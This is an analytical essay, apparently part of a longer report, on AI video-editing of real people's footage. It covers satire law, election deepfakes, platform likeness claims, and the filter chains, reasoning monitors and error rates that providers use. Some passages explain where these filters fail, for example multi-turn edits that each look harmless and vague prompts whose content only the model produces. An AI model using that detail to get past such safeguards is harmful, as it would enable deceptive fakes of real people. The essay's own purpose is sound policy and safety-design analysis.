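OpenAI adopted a version of this view for still images in March 2025, when it gave ChatGPT a new image generator. Joanne Jang, who then led the company's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower focus on real-world harm. She also wrote that AI lab employees should not be "the arbiters" of what other people may create.

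Jang argued that employees can't foresee what people will do with a new tool, and that good uses surprise them after every launch. They also tend to give possible harms more weight than benefits. Staff would ask whether anyone needs better memes when some people will use them to offend, a test that ordinary fun passes only if it outweighs the worst case anyone can imagine. Nobody notices the jokes and ideas that a refusal prevented. Some of the old refusals were even insulting. The model used to reject requests such as "make this person heavier", which implied that being heavier was offensive.

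The point about unnoticed losses is the most persuasive part of the argument, and it applies to video too. A forged resignation can make the news, along with the name of the tool used, while a comedian whose parody is blocked gives up or goes elsewhere. A company that reacts only to the errors it hears about will therefore refuse too much. Jang's conclusion about who should decide is less convincing. If a tool lets an uploader rewrite a colleague's speech, the lab's employees have still made a decision that affects the colleague, who had no part in it.

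Jang's answer for public figures was an opt-out. OpenAI did not want to judge who was "important enough", so it let anyone the model could depict opt out. UTS (2025), an Australian university, remarked in April that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could.

An opt-out suits a generator that works from text, because it can draw a recognisable likeness mainly of people whose faces appeared often in its training data, most of whom are famous. An editing tool can depict anyone, because the uploader supplies the face, and few nurses or schoolteachers would know to opt out. OpenAI kept its consent rule for edits of existing pictures, and was also stricter about video. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) quotes the company's reason for restricting public figures more tightly in Sora than in ChatGPT: very realistic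 video and sound raise concerns about likeness, misuse and deception.

### Who counts as a public figure

A provider that wants to allow mockery of powerful people has to decide who counts as powerful. A senator clearly qualifies, but a town councillor or a shopkeeper whose angry outburst went viral last week is harder to classify. Digital Watch's *MLK estate pushback prompts new Sora 2 guardrails at OpenAI* notes that OpenAI left the question unsettled when it changed Sora's rules on historical figures.

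In the US defamation case *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court recognised that someone can be a public figure in one controversy and a private person in everything else. By this standard, people may ridicule a councillor for pushing through an unpopular car park, but not for her divorce.

People in the news are not always public figures in this sense. Anyone may argue about a protest march and about a marcher who carried a rude sign, but they don't need a video edited to show her throwing a stone.

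Public status allows more mockery but does not excuse deception or sexualised edits. A fake video of a senator withdrawing from a race misleads voters as well as wronging the senator. The democratic case for allowing mockery is weak for friends and colleagues, so consent remains the better default for them. When a provider can't tell whether someone is a public figure, it is safer to treat them as private, though this gives little-known officials such as town councillors more protection from mockery than presidents get.

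### What makes an edit satire

An edit is satire if it comments on a target in a form that a reasonable viewer would not mistake for fact. The target can be a person, a party or an institution. The comment may be crude or unfair, as long as viewers can tell what the maker is ridiculing. The form includes everything in the clip that shows it is a joke, such as an absurd costume or a confession that nobody would make.

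US courts have long considered whether people could mistake a portrayal for fact. The preacher Jerry Falwell sued Hustler over a mock advertisement in which he appeared to confess to incest. A jury found that nobody could reasonably take it as a description of real events. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected his claim for emotional distress, ruling that the law protected the advertisement despite its cruelty.

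Suppose the senator has promised a balanced budget for years, and the uploader makes her sing about the deficit during a real budget speech. The uploader is criticizing her for breaking the promise, and nobody will think she really sang. If she sings nonsense instead, the video makes no comment, but under this view the tool should still make it because it deceives and harms nobody. The definition of satire matters mainly when an edit would otherwise look like an attack, for example if the song calls her a thief.

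The senator's fake withdrawal announcement also has a target, and the uploader may insist that it comments on her poor polling. But it looks and sounds like something a real senator might say, so viewers would take it as fact. Calling it a joke later doesn't make it satire. The uploader could make it satire by giving her an obviously absurd reason to withdraw, such as becoming queen of the moon.

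### Satire in American and European law

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, published a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris in which an AI imitation of her voice says she was "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody. According to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a summary by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing.

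One of the laws, AB 2839, prohibited people from distributing altered video or sound that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of election and would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Satirists could distribute such material only if they labeled it in a prescribed format. Anyone who received a prohibited video could sue.

A federal judge, John Mendez, suspended most of California's AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled it unconstitutional in August 2025. In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state has a compelling interest in honest elections. It cited 2024 robocalls, allegedly from President Biden, that urged New Hampshire voters not to vote. But the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered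 one, which amounted to viewpoint discrimination. The law also applied before anyone had suffered harm, and let almost anyone sue.

The judge thought California had less restrictive options. People whose reputations suffer can already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy, and others can answer a false video with facts. California could also have limited the ban to false statements about when, where and how to vote. A provider could adopt that narrower rule for its own tool, since a false polling date is easy to check and has little value as comment.

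The judge also rejected the compulsory label, which would have filled a phone's whole screen and, as AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* reports, "would kill the joke". According to Kohls's lawyers, the judge also found the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether the Harris video broke it. If the state's lawyers couldn't apply the test to one well-known video, a filter with a few seconds to decide will often misapply it.

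The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to act against election deepfakes that their users posted. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests instead on the law's conflict with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026.

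These rulings don't settle the matter nationally. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) reports that by June 2026 more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media that apply to political advertising, most often requiring a label. But Montana, like California, has lost in court. A judge there ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking such a law, Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

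Article 50 of the EU's AI Act relaxes the disclosure rule for deepfakes in "evidently" satirical, artistic or fictional works. Their makers need only disclose that the work contains a deepfake, in a way that doesn't spoil it. A line in the closing credits might be enough. The exception doesn't cover satire that viewers may take for real, and national laws on defamation and image rights still apply.

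None of these rules obliges a private company to make a satirical video. The First Amendment limits what governments may do, as Mendez noted in a 2024 ruling described in JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election* (2024). Google may therefore refuse to edit footage of a senator so that she appears to sing, and Runway may require her permission. Security Boulevard's *Red Pilling of Politics* (2025) makes the same point about platforms, which may choose to label or remove deepfakes even where the state can't force them to.

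The judge's reasons still matter for a company that writes its own rules, because a vague rule can discourage satire no matter who imposes it. If every company with a good model refused to depict politicians, a satirist without a film studio would lose nearly as much as under a legal ban.

### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The total is a poor measure of deception, because campaigns also use AI to make harmless pictures, such as a handshake, that they would once have bought as stock footage.

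The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October. More than 70% did not disclose it, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The true share may be higher, because one way the group finds these ads is by searching for AI disclaimers (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026), so it is more likely to miss ads without them. But the share without disclosure doesn't show how many of the ads were deceptive, since an unlabelled AI-made handshake, for example, misleads nobody about a candidate.

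The ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, are a better test. Rogelberg describes one by Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, in which an AI-generated Talarico delivers a fabricated monologue. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several by other groups. The last column of the table is a judgement based on these descriptions.

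| What the ad shows | What is real | Would a reasonable viewer take it for a recording? |
|---|---|---|
| Talarico, in a dress, sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children | He has expressed love for transgender children who came to the state capitol | No |
| He rolls out a welcome mat at the border while men with guns cheer | He wanted a "giant welcome mat" at the border, but also "a lock on the door" | Probably not |
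| He reads out his old posts on X | He wrote the posts | Probably |
| He writes in a Bible with a crayon and speaks about God and gender | Rogelberg mentions no real speech behind it | Some viewers would |

The song is similar to the singing senator example, and it shows a weakness in the definition of satire. Viewers can see that Talarico never sang it and still believe that he supports "changing the gender of all your offspring", as the lyrics suggest. He has said that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. But a video tool can't check every candidate's position on every issue, and political cartoons have always exaggerated. Supporters of this view would have the tool make the song and leave Talarico and journalists to correct the claim, though they have to accept that some viewers will believe it anyway.

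The ad with the old posts is the reverse, since the words are Talarico's own but his tone and expression are invented. A tool could refuse this edit with little loss, because the campaign could make the same point by showing the posts on screen.

In Paxton's ad, the crayon signals mockery, but someone half watching could take the monologue for a real speech. Talarico called such ads lies. If one silly object were enough to make an edit satire, a forger could pass off any fake as satire by adding a crayon. To count as satire, an edit should invent words or actions that are themselves too absurd to believe.

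Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that these ads may influence even voters who recognise them as AI. The experiments with labelled false confessions found a similar effect. Satirists can fairly reply that ridicule is supposed to influence people, but that defends only the song's mockery, not its false claim about what Talarico wants.

Politicians use AI parody themselves. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Newsom has posted AI videos of a cartoonishly oafish JD Vance, although he signed California's laws against election deepfakes. Because most of the midterm ads favoured one party, a provider that tightens its rules will probably face accusations of bias. Judging every candidate's video by its form would be easier to defend than deciding case by case which jokes go too far.

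### Parody without its caption

Critics object that a parody can lose its context when people share it. Kohls had labelled the Harris video as a parody, but Elon Musk soon shared it on X without saying so, and people who saw his post had to recognise the joke from the clip itself.

In the California case, the state's expert argued that political deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter them. An expert for the other side replied that Community Notes, which X users write to correct misleading posts, and the chatbot Grok already work on a large scale. The judge sided with Kohls because California had not shown that such remedies would fail. Since the ruling rested on what California failed to prove, it is weak evidence that the remedies work. They also have to do more than before because, according to The Express Tribune (2026), Meta and X have replaced professional fact-checking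 with notes by users.

A tool can meet much of the objection by judging the clip without a caption, which it usually hasn't seen. Even a five-second excerpt of the singing senator, shared on its own, is still recognizable as a joke. If only the title or channel name reveals that a video is a joke, the tool should treat the edit as deceptive. People can also cut a clip just before the punchline, so an edit where the senator speaks plausibly for a minute before saying something absurd is riskier than one where the senator sings throughout.

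This rule would block some good satire. Regular readers of The Babylon Bee, a satirical website that joined Kohls's lawsuit, know that its stories are invented, and part of the fun is that they sound almost true. A stranger who sees a realistic clip from the site elsewhere may not know it is invented. A provider could agree to make such deadpan videos only if they carry a permanent "parody" mark in the picture. The mark would spoil some jokes, but a satirist who disliked it could make the absurdity more obvious instead.

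### Judging the video after publication

A provider could make most edits and leave platforms to judge the published videos, instead of trying to predict harm itself. A platform sees the title, the channel and sometimes a complaint from the person shown, none of which the tool has when the request arrives.

YouTube already makes such judgements. People can ask it to remove realistic altered or AI-generated videos that show their face or use their voice. The factors listed in its privacy guidelines include whether the uploader disclosed the alteration, whether the video has value as parody, satire or a contribution to the public interest, and whether it shows a public figure in sensitive behaviour, such as a crime, violence or the endorsement of a product. YouTube does not grant every request, according to its help page on likeness detection.

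A likeness claim can block a video completely. In August 2026 YouTube announced four grounds on which uploaders can dispute one, as Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports:

- The depicted person gave explicit, documented consent.
- The video is parody or satire, or serves the public interest.
- The recording is authentic, with no AI alteration.
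- The person named in the claim does not appear in the video.

Consent and satire are separate grounds, so a comedian can satirize a senator without permission, and a filmmaker with an actor's signed release doesn't have to be making satire. The authenticity ground helps people who publish real footage that a politician wants to dismiss as fake.

It is unclear how well the process works. Rijo notes that YouTube did not announce how long a review takes, whether a person examines every dispute, or what share of disputes succeed. Creators had reported in November 2025 that YouTube rejected appeals within minutes of receiving them.

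Delay before an election can hurt either the senator or the parody's maker. If someone publishes the false withdrawal the evening before the vote, many people may watch it before the senator's staff find it. If the senator files a claim against the parody song that evening, YouTube may block it until the polls have closed. In 2024 YouTube gave uploaders 48 hours to respond to a privacy complaint before it began a review, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube will remove videos that include “realistic” genAI recreations of people’s faces*.

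Many harmful videos never reach a platform that could review them. An uploader can email the forged resignation straight to the colleague's manager, and the colleague may not learn of it until the manager has acted. Even on YouTube, only the person shown or an authorised representative can make a likeness claim, so a deceived viewer would have to report the video another way.

Review after publication suits political satire much better than forgeries of private people. Satirists want a large audience, and a senator has staff who will notice the video. A tool can allow a borderline joke about her budget speech because others can still judge it later. It has less reason to allow a realistic fake of her resigning, which may do its damage once a single person has seen it.

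## How automatic filters reach a decision

To stop the senator's false withdrawal before anyone sees it, a video tool has to decide within the few minutes it takes to make the clip, usually without a human reviewer. It relies on a chain of filters, most of which are classifiers, programs that sort text, pictures or sound into categories such as "sexual" or "shows a child".

No provider has published the full sequence of filter steps for edits of uploaded footage. Sora 2 is the best documented case, but it did not accept uploaded video at launch, and OpenAI has since shut the model down. The first Sora did accept clips, and in 2024 OpenAI described how its filters handled them. Google still offers such edits but explains much less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) mentions "advanced production filters" without describing them, and in its developer guide, Google adds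 only that filters check both prompts and generated videos and vary by region. The sequence below therefore combines steps from several products, and their order is partly inferred.

### The false withdrawal, step by step

Suppose a tool offers speech edits but forbids deceptive ones. A user uploads a ten-second clip of a senator promising at a rally to fight for every vote, and writes, "Change the ending so she says she is leaving the race."

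The provider first checks the account and the region. Google limits uploads by region, and some functions are open only to approved customers. OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*, a guide for developers, limited edits of uploaded video to "eligible customers", who had to ask the sales team. Region can also affect what a model may show. According to a reply to matstops in *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, Google's older video model Veo 3.1 may generate adults but not children in the EU, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa. None of these checks depends on the edit itself, so the false withdrawal would get the same result as a wedding video.

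Next, software scans the upload for faces, children and well-known people. The first Sora compared uploads with known child abuse material, and a classifier predicted whether anyone in a picture was under 18. Google Cloud, which sells Google's models to businesses, lists "Child" and "Celebrity" among Veo's filter categories. Gemini Omni seems to have a similar check. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, the developer Xerost quotes an error message that appeared after an artist's photo was uploaded, before generation began. Google evidently recognises some famous faces in still pictures, though it does not explain how. In the example, the scan finds one adult and matches her to the senator. A tool that refuses all edits of prominent people would refuse the request at this point, while one that allows satire has to keep checking.

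Text classifiers and blocklists (lists of forbidden words) then check the instruction. It probably passes, because it contains no name, insult or sexual term, and people leave races of all kinds.

A filter is first likely to catch the edit when it examines the instruction and the footage together. For the first Sora, OpenAI customised one of its GPT language models to detect "violating combinations" by giving it the upload, the prompt and the output at once. OpenAI also had a filter for deceptive election content that covered both text and video. Footage of a campaign rally and the words "leaving the race" suggest false election news only in combination. Such checks are slow, but OpenAI said they can run while the model generates the video, so they don't add to the user's wait.

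The last filters check the finished clip. Sora 2's filters examined frames, a transcript of the sound and a written description of what happens in the video. The first Sora scanned one frame per second for deceptive election content and two for child safety, so at 24 frames per second it would have examined 10 or 20 of the 240 frames in the 10-second clip. All of them would show a senator speaking at a rally, so a filter would need the transcript to find the false part. For the protester who now throws a stone, the transcript would not help, and the filter would have to rely on the frames and the written description.

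| Step | What providers document | What is unknown or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Account and region | Regional limits and approved customers (Google, OpenAI) | Whether a user's past requests affect the decision |
| Upload | Checks for minors (first Sora, Veo) and prominent people (Veo, a Gemini Omni error message) | How Google recognises people, and whether it checks video as it checks pictures |
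| Instruction | Text classifiers and blocklists (OpenAI), prompt filters (Google) | Gemini Omni's categories |
| Instruction with footage | One language model received both (first Sora) | Whether Google does the same |
| Output | Frames, transcript and scene description (Sora 2), filters on generated video (Google) | Whether any filter compares the result with the original clip |

Users can sometimes infer which step stopped them. Veo returns an error message when it blocks an input, and fewer videos than requested when it blocks an output. In *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives*, a developer describes jobs that finished without an error but returned no video, only a notice about a problem with the audio. In *Omni video editing instantly rejects harmless prompts in Flow and Gemini app*, a user describes asking for a green colour grade and being refused before generation began, which suggests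 an input filter. But error messages are weak evidence, since Segmind's *Gemini Omni Flash Keeps Rejecting Your Prompts?*, a vendor's informal test of 16 requests, found that most of the model's policy errors were not policy blocks.

### The reasoning monitor

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers build an ordinary classifier by collecting thousands of examples, labeling them as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and training the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from the labels. If the provider later changes the policy, for example to allow parodies of politicians, it has to retrain the classifier.

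Sora 2's output checks included a reasoning monitor, a model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies. This monitor is almost certainly Safety Reasoner, which checked Sora 2's outputs as they were generated. Safety Reasoner takes the written policy and the content as input, works out how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. Because the policy is part of the input, OpenAI can change a rule by editing the text. The company often starts a new product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

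This flexibility uses a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of the total. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the monitor, so the monitor supplements ordinary classifiers instead of replacing them.

Suppose a policy forbids false announcements by candidates unless the content is too absurd to believe. A reasoning monitor could block an edit in which a senator falsely announces that she is withdrawing from a race, but allow one in which she says she is withdrawing to become queen of the moon. An ordinary classifier might confuse the two because most of the words are the same.

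Even a monitor that reasons well can fail if it receives only the finished clip. Candidates do sometimes withdraw, and a monitor whose training ended months ago cannot determine whether this senator has. If it also receives the original clip, it can compare the two transcripts and find that the senator never said those words at that rally. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor in that image generator, released in April 2026, already checks inputs as well as outputs. An editing tool could use the same arrangement to compare the transcripts.

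### Scores, cut-offs and filters in series

A classifier usually scores content, for example from 0 to 1, by how strongly it resembles forbidden examples. The provider chooses a cut-off, and the system blocks everything that scores above it.

Suppose a filter for election deception scores the false withdrawal at 0.72, the singing senator at 0.55 and a colour change in a campaign video at 0.08. If the rules allow satire, a cut-off of 0.6 gives the right result in all three cases. A cut-off of 0.5 wrongly blocks the song, and one of 0.8 lets the false withdrawal through. But if the queen-of-the-moon version scores 0.78, no cut-off can block the false withdrawal and allow this joke, because the joke scores higher. Only a better classifier, or one with more information, can separate them.

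One system can use several cut-offs. The first version of Sora used stricter ones for uploaded images than for text prompts. In Sora 2, signs of a possible minor in an upload led to tighter limits on everything the user made from it. So if the classifier mistakes a young adult for a child, the system may refuse an edit that it would have allowed for an older-looking person. OpenAI acknowledged research suggesting that such classifiers may systematically underestimate the age of people from certain racial groups.

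Google Cloud offers businesses some content filters with adjustable thresholds and others they cannot change, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. In *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard*, an advertiser reports that Veo refused to animate a picture of a grandfather and grandson on a forest path, although the advertiser had allowed all people and set the filter to block only high-risk content. The error code belongs to Google's "Child" category, for which Google must also have approved the customer's project. The picture may have had a very low risk score and been refused because the project lacked that approval.

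When any one of several filters can block a request, adding filters raises recall, the share of forbidden edits that the system blocks. It also raises the share of permitted edits that the system wrongly refuses. If filter i blocks a share rᵢ of forbidden edits and wᵢ of permitted ones, and the filters err independently, then

recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

wrong refusals = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…(1 − wₙ)

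Three filters that each catch 70% of forbidden edits and wrongly block 2% of permitted ones would together catch 97.3% and wrongly block 5.9%.

Real filters tend to miss some of the same cases, so combining them helps less than it would if their misses were independent. When OpenAI tested *ChatGPT Images 2.0* in its standard mode on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, the prompt filter caught 77.2% of those pictures and the image filter caught 87.3%. Together they caught 96.1%, compared with the 97.1% expected from independent filters with the same rates.

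A provider can also require two filters to agree before it blocks anything. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. Suppose the small classifier sends the reasoner 95% of forbidden requests and 20% of permitted ones, and the reasoner blocks 90% of the forbidden requests it receives and 5% of the permitted ones. Recall is then 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and the rate of wrong refusals falls to 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. The slower reasoner examines only a fifth of the permitted requests, but forbidden requests that the small classifier misses get no second check.

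### Harmless instructions and harmful clips

The same instruction can be harmless for one clip and harmful for another. One sample prompt in Google's developer guide makes a phone invisible, which tidies up an advertisement but removes evidence from dashcam footage of a driver just before a crash. Another changes the text on a sign. This is harmless on a shop front, but it could put a racist slogan on a protester's placard. The protester would then appear to express an opinion they never held, even though the edit didn't alter their voice or lips.

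A harmless request can also look harmful from its text alone. "Make them shoot each other" sounds violent, but the clip may show two friends with water pistols. A filter that checks only the text would block this edit and allow the one with the invisible phone.

The harmful words may not appear in the instruction. If the uploader asks for the senator to "announce some shocking news", the model generates the announcement itself. It might be about a new puppy or a criminal charge, and no filter can detect which until the clip exists.

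Editing a video over several turns of conversation makes the judgement harder. Users of the Gemini app can keep changing a video within one chat, and Oberoi lists multi-turn editing among the features of Gemini Omni 1.2. Suppose a colleague laughs at her kitchen table and says, "I quit sugar." One edit replaces the kitchen with an office, the next removes her laugh, and a third cuts the last word. Each change is small and has an innocent use, but together they make a remark about her diet look like a resignation.

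A filter that compares each version only with the previous one may find just three minor changes. To detect that the colleague's meaning has changed, it has to compare the latest version with the original upload. The tool should also keep treating the clip as footage of a real person after the model has regenerated every frame. Otherwise, its rules for uploads would stop applying after the first edit.

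This comparison requires the provider to store the original for as long as the user keeps editing, which slightly reduces privacy. It also works only if the upload was genuine. If someone had already cut the word "sugar" in another program, the tool would treat the false sentence as the colleague's own.

### Facts that the file does not contain

The rules discussed so far depend on facts about the edit, the person and the world outside the clip. Filters can find only some of these facts in the files.

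| Fact | Which rules depend on it | What the system can learn from the files |
|---|---|---|
| Which words or actions changed | Bans on speech edits, rules on deception | Most of it, by comparing the original with the result |
| Whether the result looks like a real recording | Exceptions for satire | Much of it, from the content of the result |
| Who the person is | Rules on public figures | A face match can suggest a name |
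| How old the person is | Rules on minors | An estimate from appearance |
| Whether the person agreed | Consent rules | Nothing |
| How the uploader and the person are related | Parental permission, consent of relatives | Nothing |
| What the video is for | Rules on fraud and harassment | Sometimes a hint in the instruction |
| Who will see it, and with what caption | Rules on deception | Nothing |

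A filter can lack the fact that should decide a case, as Xerost's complaint shows. The developer was building a service that puts fans into videos with an artist, and reports having a signed licence from the artist and the artist's agency. The filter could detect the famous face but had no way to detect the contract. A similar problem affected a children's platform in Turkey that relies on parents' consent, because a photo of a child looks the same whether a parent or a stranger uploads it. The platform's request for approval, *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation (image-to-video)*, quotes the same "Child" error code that the advertiser received.

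Better classifiers would not solve this problem, because the information they need is not in the picture. It has to come from elsewhere, such as a list of approved customers or a record of the depicted person's consent. Google uses an approval list for Veo, but approval applies to a customer's whole project, so it is a rough substitute for permission from each person shown.

The files also do not show who will watch the clip, so the tool would have to refuse even a scriptwriter who wants the false withdrawal for a television drama, unless the clip itself made clear that it was fiction.

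Every rule that depends on a fact the filter doesn't have needs a default. For example, the filter could refuse any request to undress someone but allow warmer colours in a wedding video.

### Matching famous and private faces

Software can detect that a clip contains a face without identifying anyone. Sora 2's developer interface rejected every input image with a human face, so it needed no list of names. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 appears to have a similar filter. Cloudflare, which offers access to the model, documents a separate process for AI-generated characters because "face or deepfake detection" would otherwise block them. Face detection intrudes little on privacy, but blocking every face is too broad for an editing tool because it would stop a lecturer from dubbing their own lecture.

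Face matching goes further and compares the face with stored ones. A typical system converts each face into a list of several hundred numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. For two lists a and b, it can calculate

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is close to 1 when the lists are nearly proportional. If it exceeds a cut-off, the system reports a match. A high similarity is evidence of identity but doesn't prove it, since the uploader may have filmed a twin or an impersonator.

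The chance of a wrong match grows with the number of stored faces. Suppose the system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. About 1% of ordinary faces would then match someone on a list of 10,000 politicians and celebrities, and a wedding video with thirty guests would have about a 26% chance of at least one wrong match. If the database held 100 million private people, each face would match about a hundred strangers, so the system could not identify who was in the clip.

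The database itself would also be dangerous. To recognise every nurse, teacher and schoolchild, a provider would have to collect their faces and names in advance, mostly from people who have never used its tool. Anyone who stole the database or gained legal access to it could identify strangers in a crowd, and people cannot change their faces after a leak as they would a password. Public figures lose much less from being on a matching list, because their names and pictures are already public and being recognised is part of public life.

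Checking uploads against even a short list of public figures intrudes somewhat on privacy, because the system has to convert every face in an upload into numbers, and most of those faces are not on the list. The provider can limit the intrusion by deleting the numbers as soon as the comparison ends.

A match can lead to opposite decisions under different rules. Google uses recognition to refuse pictures of prominent people. A tool that allows satire of politicians but requires consent for private people would use a match to permit the singing senator. If that tool failed to recognise the senator, it would treat her as a private person and wrongly refuse the parody. If it mistook a shop assistant for her, it might let someone mock the shop assistant without consent.

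For private people, a provider can compare a face with one enrolled person's instead of searching a database of millions. Seedance offers this for people who agree to appear. According to APIYI, which resells access to the model, an actor opens a link on their phone and passes a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. The system checks that the face in later uploads is consistent with the verified actor's. ComfyUI, a program for building AI workflows, gives the verified actor an ID that users can save, so the actor does not have to repeat the liveness check.

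If the filter makes only one comparison, the assumed risk of a wrong match stays at one in a million, and the provider stores faces only of people who chose to enrol.

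## What is known about wrong refusals and misses

OpenAI published the most detailed error rates for any video tool's filters when it launched Sora 2. The rates cover both wrong refusals and misses, but Sora 2 did not accept uploaded video at the time and has since closed. For tools that do edit a user's own clip, the public evidence consists of complaints and of tests on related tasks.

### OpenAI's figures for Sora 2

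OpenAI took thousands of prompts that testers had collected while probing the filters and ran them through a version of Sora 2 without the usual refusals, so every prompt produced a video. It graded the videos, then checked which ones the filters would have blocked.

OpenAI reports two percentages for each category. Recall, which it calls "not_unsafe", is the share of forbidden videos that the filters blocked. The pass rate, which it calls "not_overrefuse", is the share of permitted videos that the filters let through. Subtracting recall from 100% gives the miss rate, and subtracting the pass rate from 100% gives the wrong-refusal rate.

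| Category | Recall | Pass rate | Misses | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, without a likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 4.48% | 1.33% |
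| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 3.18% | 0.89% |

The second row matters most for footage of real people. At these rates, the filters would miss 16 of 1,000 forbidden sexual videos that use someone's likeness and block 24 of 1,000 permitted ones.

The self-harm row has the highest recall and the lowest pass rate, a pattern that a strict cut-off would produce. The filters did better on both measures when a sexual video used a likeness. A stricter cut-off can't explain that, because it would have lowered the pass rate. The extra classifiers OpenAI applied to videos of real people may have helped, and the test videos that used a likeness may also have been easier to judge.

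The figures cover only the checks on finished videos. Sora 2 also blocked some prompts before generating anything, so the whole system probably let through fewer forbidden requests and wrongly refused more permitted ones than the table suggests. However, the permitted videos apparently came from the same testing as the forbidden ones, so many were probably borderline, and ordinary requests may have passed more often.

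OpenAI does not give the number of videos in each category. A recall of 98.40% could mean 2 misses among 125 videos or 16 among 1,000, and the smaller sample would be much weaker evidence.

The table has no row for consent, impersonation, satire or fraud. Its political row is the closest to the senator's false withdrawal, but persuading voters is different from inventing an event. The filters also never had to compare an edited clip with its original.

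### Complaints about Sora and Gemini Omni

The launch figures may have been out of date within days, because OpenAI soon tightened the filters. According to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, users in the first week made videos of SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform and of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shoplifting. Eight days after launch, people were struggling to generate anything without getting an error message about violations. When the reporter asked for Dracula in Paris, the app warned of possible "similarity to third-party content". It also refused Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, which are in the public domain.

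If OpenAI meant to block only protected characters, those refusals were wrong. They involved fictional characters, so they are weak evidence of how Sora treated real people. But they show how quickly a provider under pressure can change its error rates.

Users of Gemini Omni have complained about refusals of edits that Google's written rules allow. In *Omni video editing instantly rejects harmless prompts in Flow and Gemini app*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reports that Google's video tool Flow rejected a request for a green colour grade as harmful content. Another user uploaded a phone video of themselves, asked to be shown in an astronaut suit, and was told that this was "against our policies".

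According to the thread, an earlier bug made simple editing prompts trigger the filters by mistake, so Google may have known of the problem. Google's staff did not address the cause in their reply. They told people who used the Gemini app to send feedback through the app's settings, because the forum was for developers.

These posts show that some users could not make harmless edits, but nobody can calculate a rate from them because Google has not published the number of requests. Fifty complaints would be 5% of 1,000 requests but 0.0005% of 10 million. Most people who get a refusal don't write to a forum, and people who get their video have no reason to. Misses are even harder to count this way, because someone who has made a fake video of someone resigning will not report it. Misses tend to become public only when there are many, as with Grok's undressing edits.

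Some reported refusals may also have nothing to do with the content of the edit. A user in Paris couldn't even change the colour grade of an uploaded video, because Google has switched off edits of uploaded videos there. A server fault can block an edit too. Counting these failures as wrong refusals makes the filter look stricter than it is.

Users often cannot tell whether an edit failed because of a safety filter, a technical limit or a random error. *Unexplained Rejections of Simple Video Edits by Gemini Omni Flash* describes an attempt to replace a character in a video with one from a still picture, which produced only a generic failure message. Even if a filter blocked the edit, the refusal may have been correct, because replacing one person with another can be a forbidden edit.

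### Tests with famous people

In October 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested six generators by asking each to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at the scene of a protest. Columbia Journalism Review describes the results for five of the six.

| Generator | Public figures shown at a protest |
|---|---|
| Grok | All fifteen, but with a poor likeness of Zohran Mamdani |
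| Meta AI | All except Taylor Swift, also with a poor likeness of Mamdani |
| ChatGPT's 4o image generator | About half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York |
| Gemini | Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and Andrew Cuomo, among others or alone |
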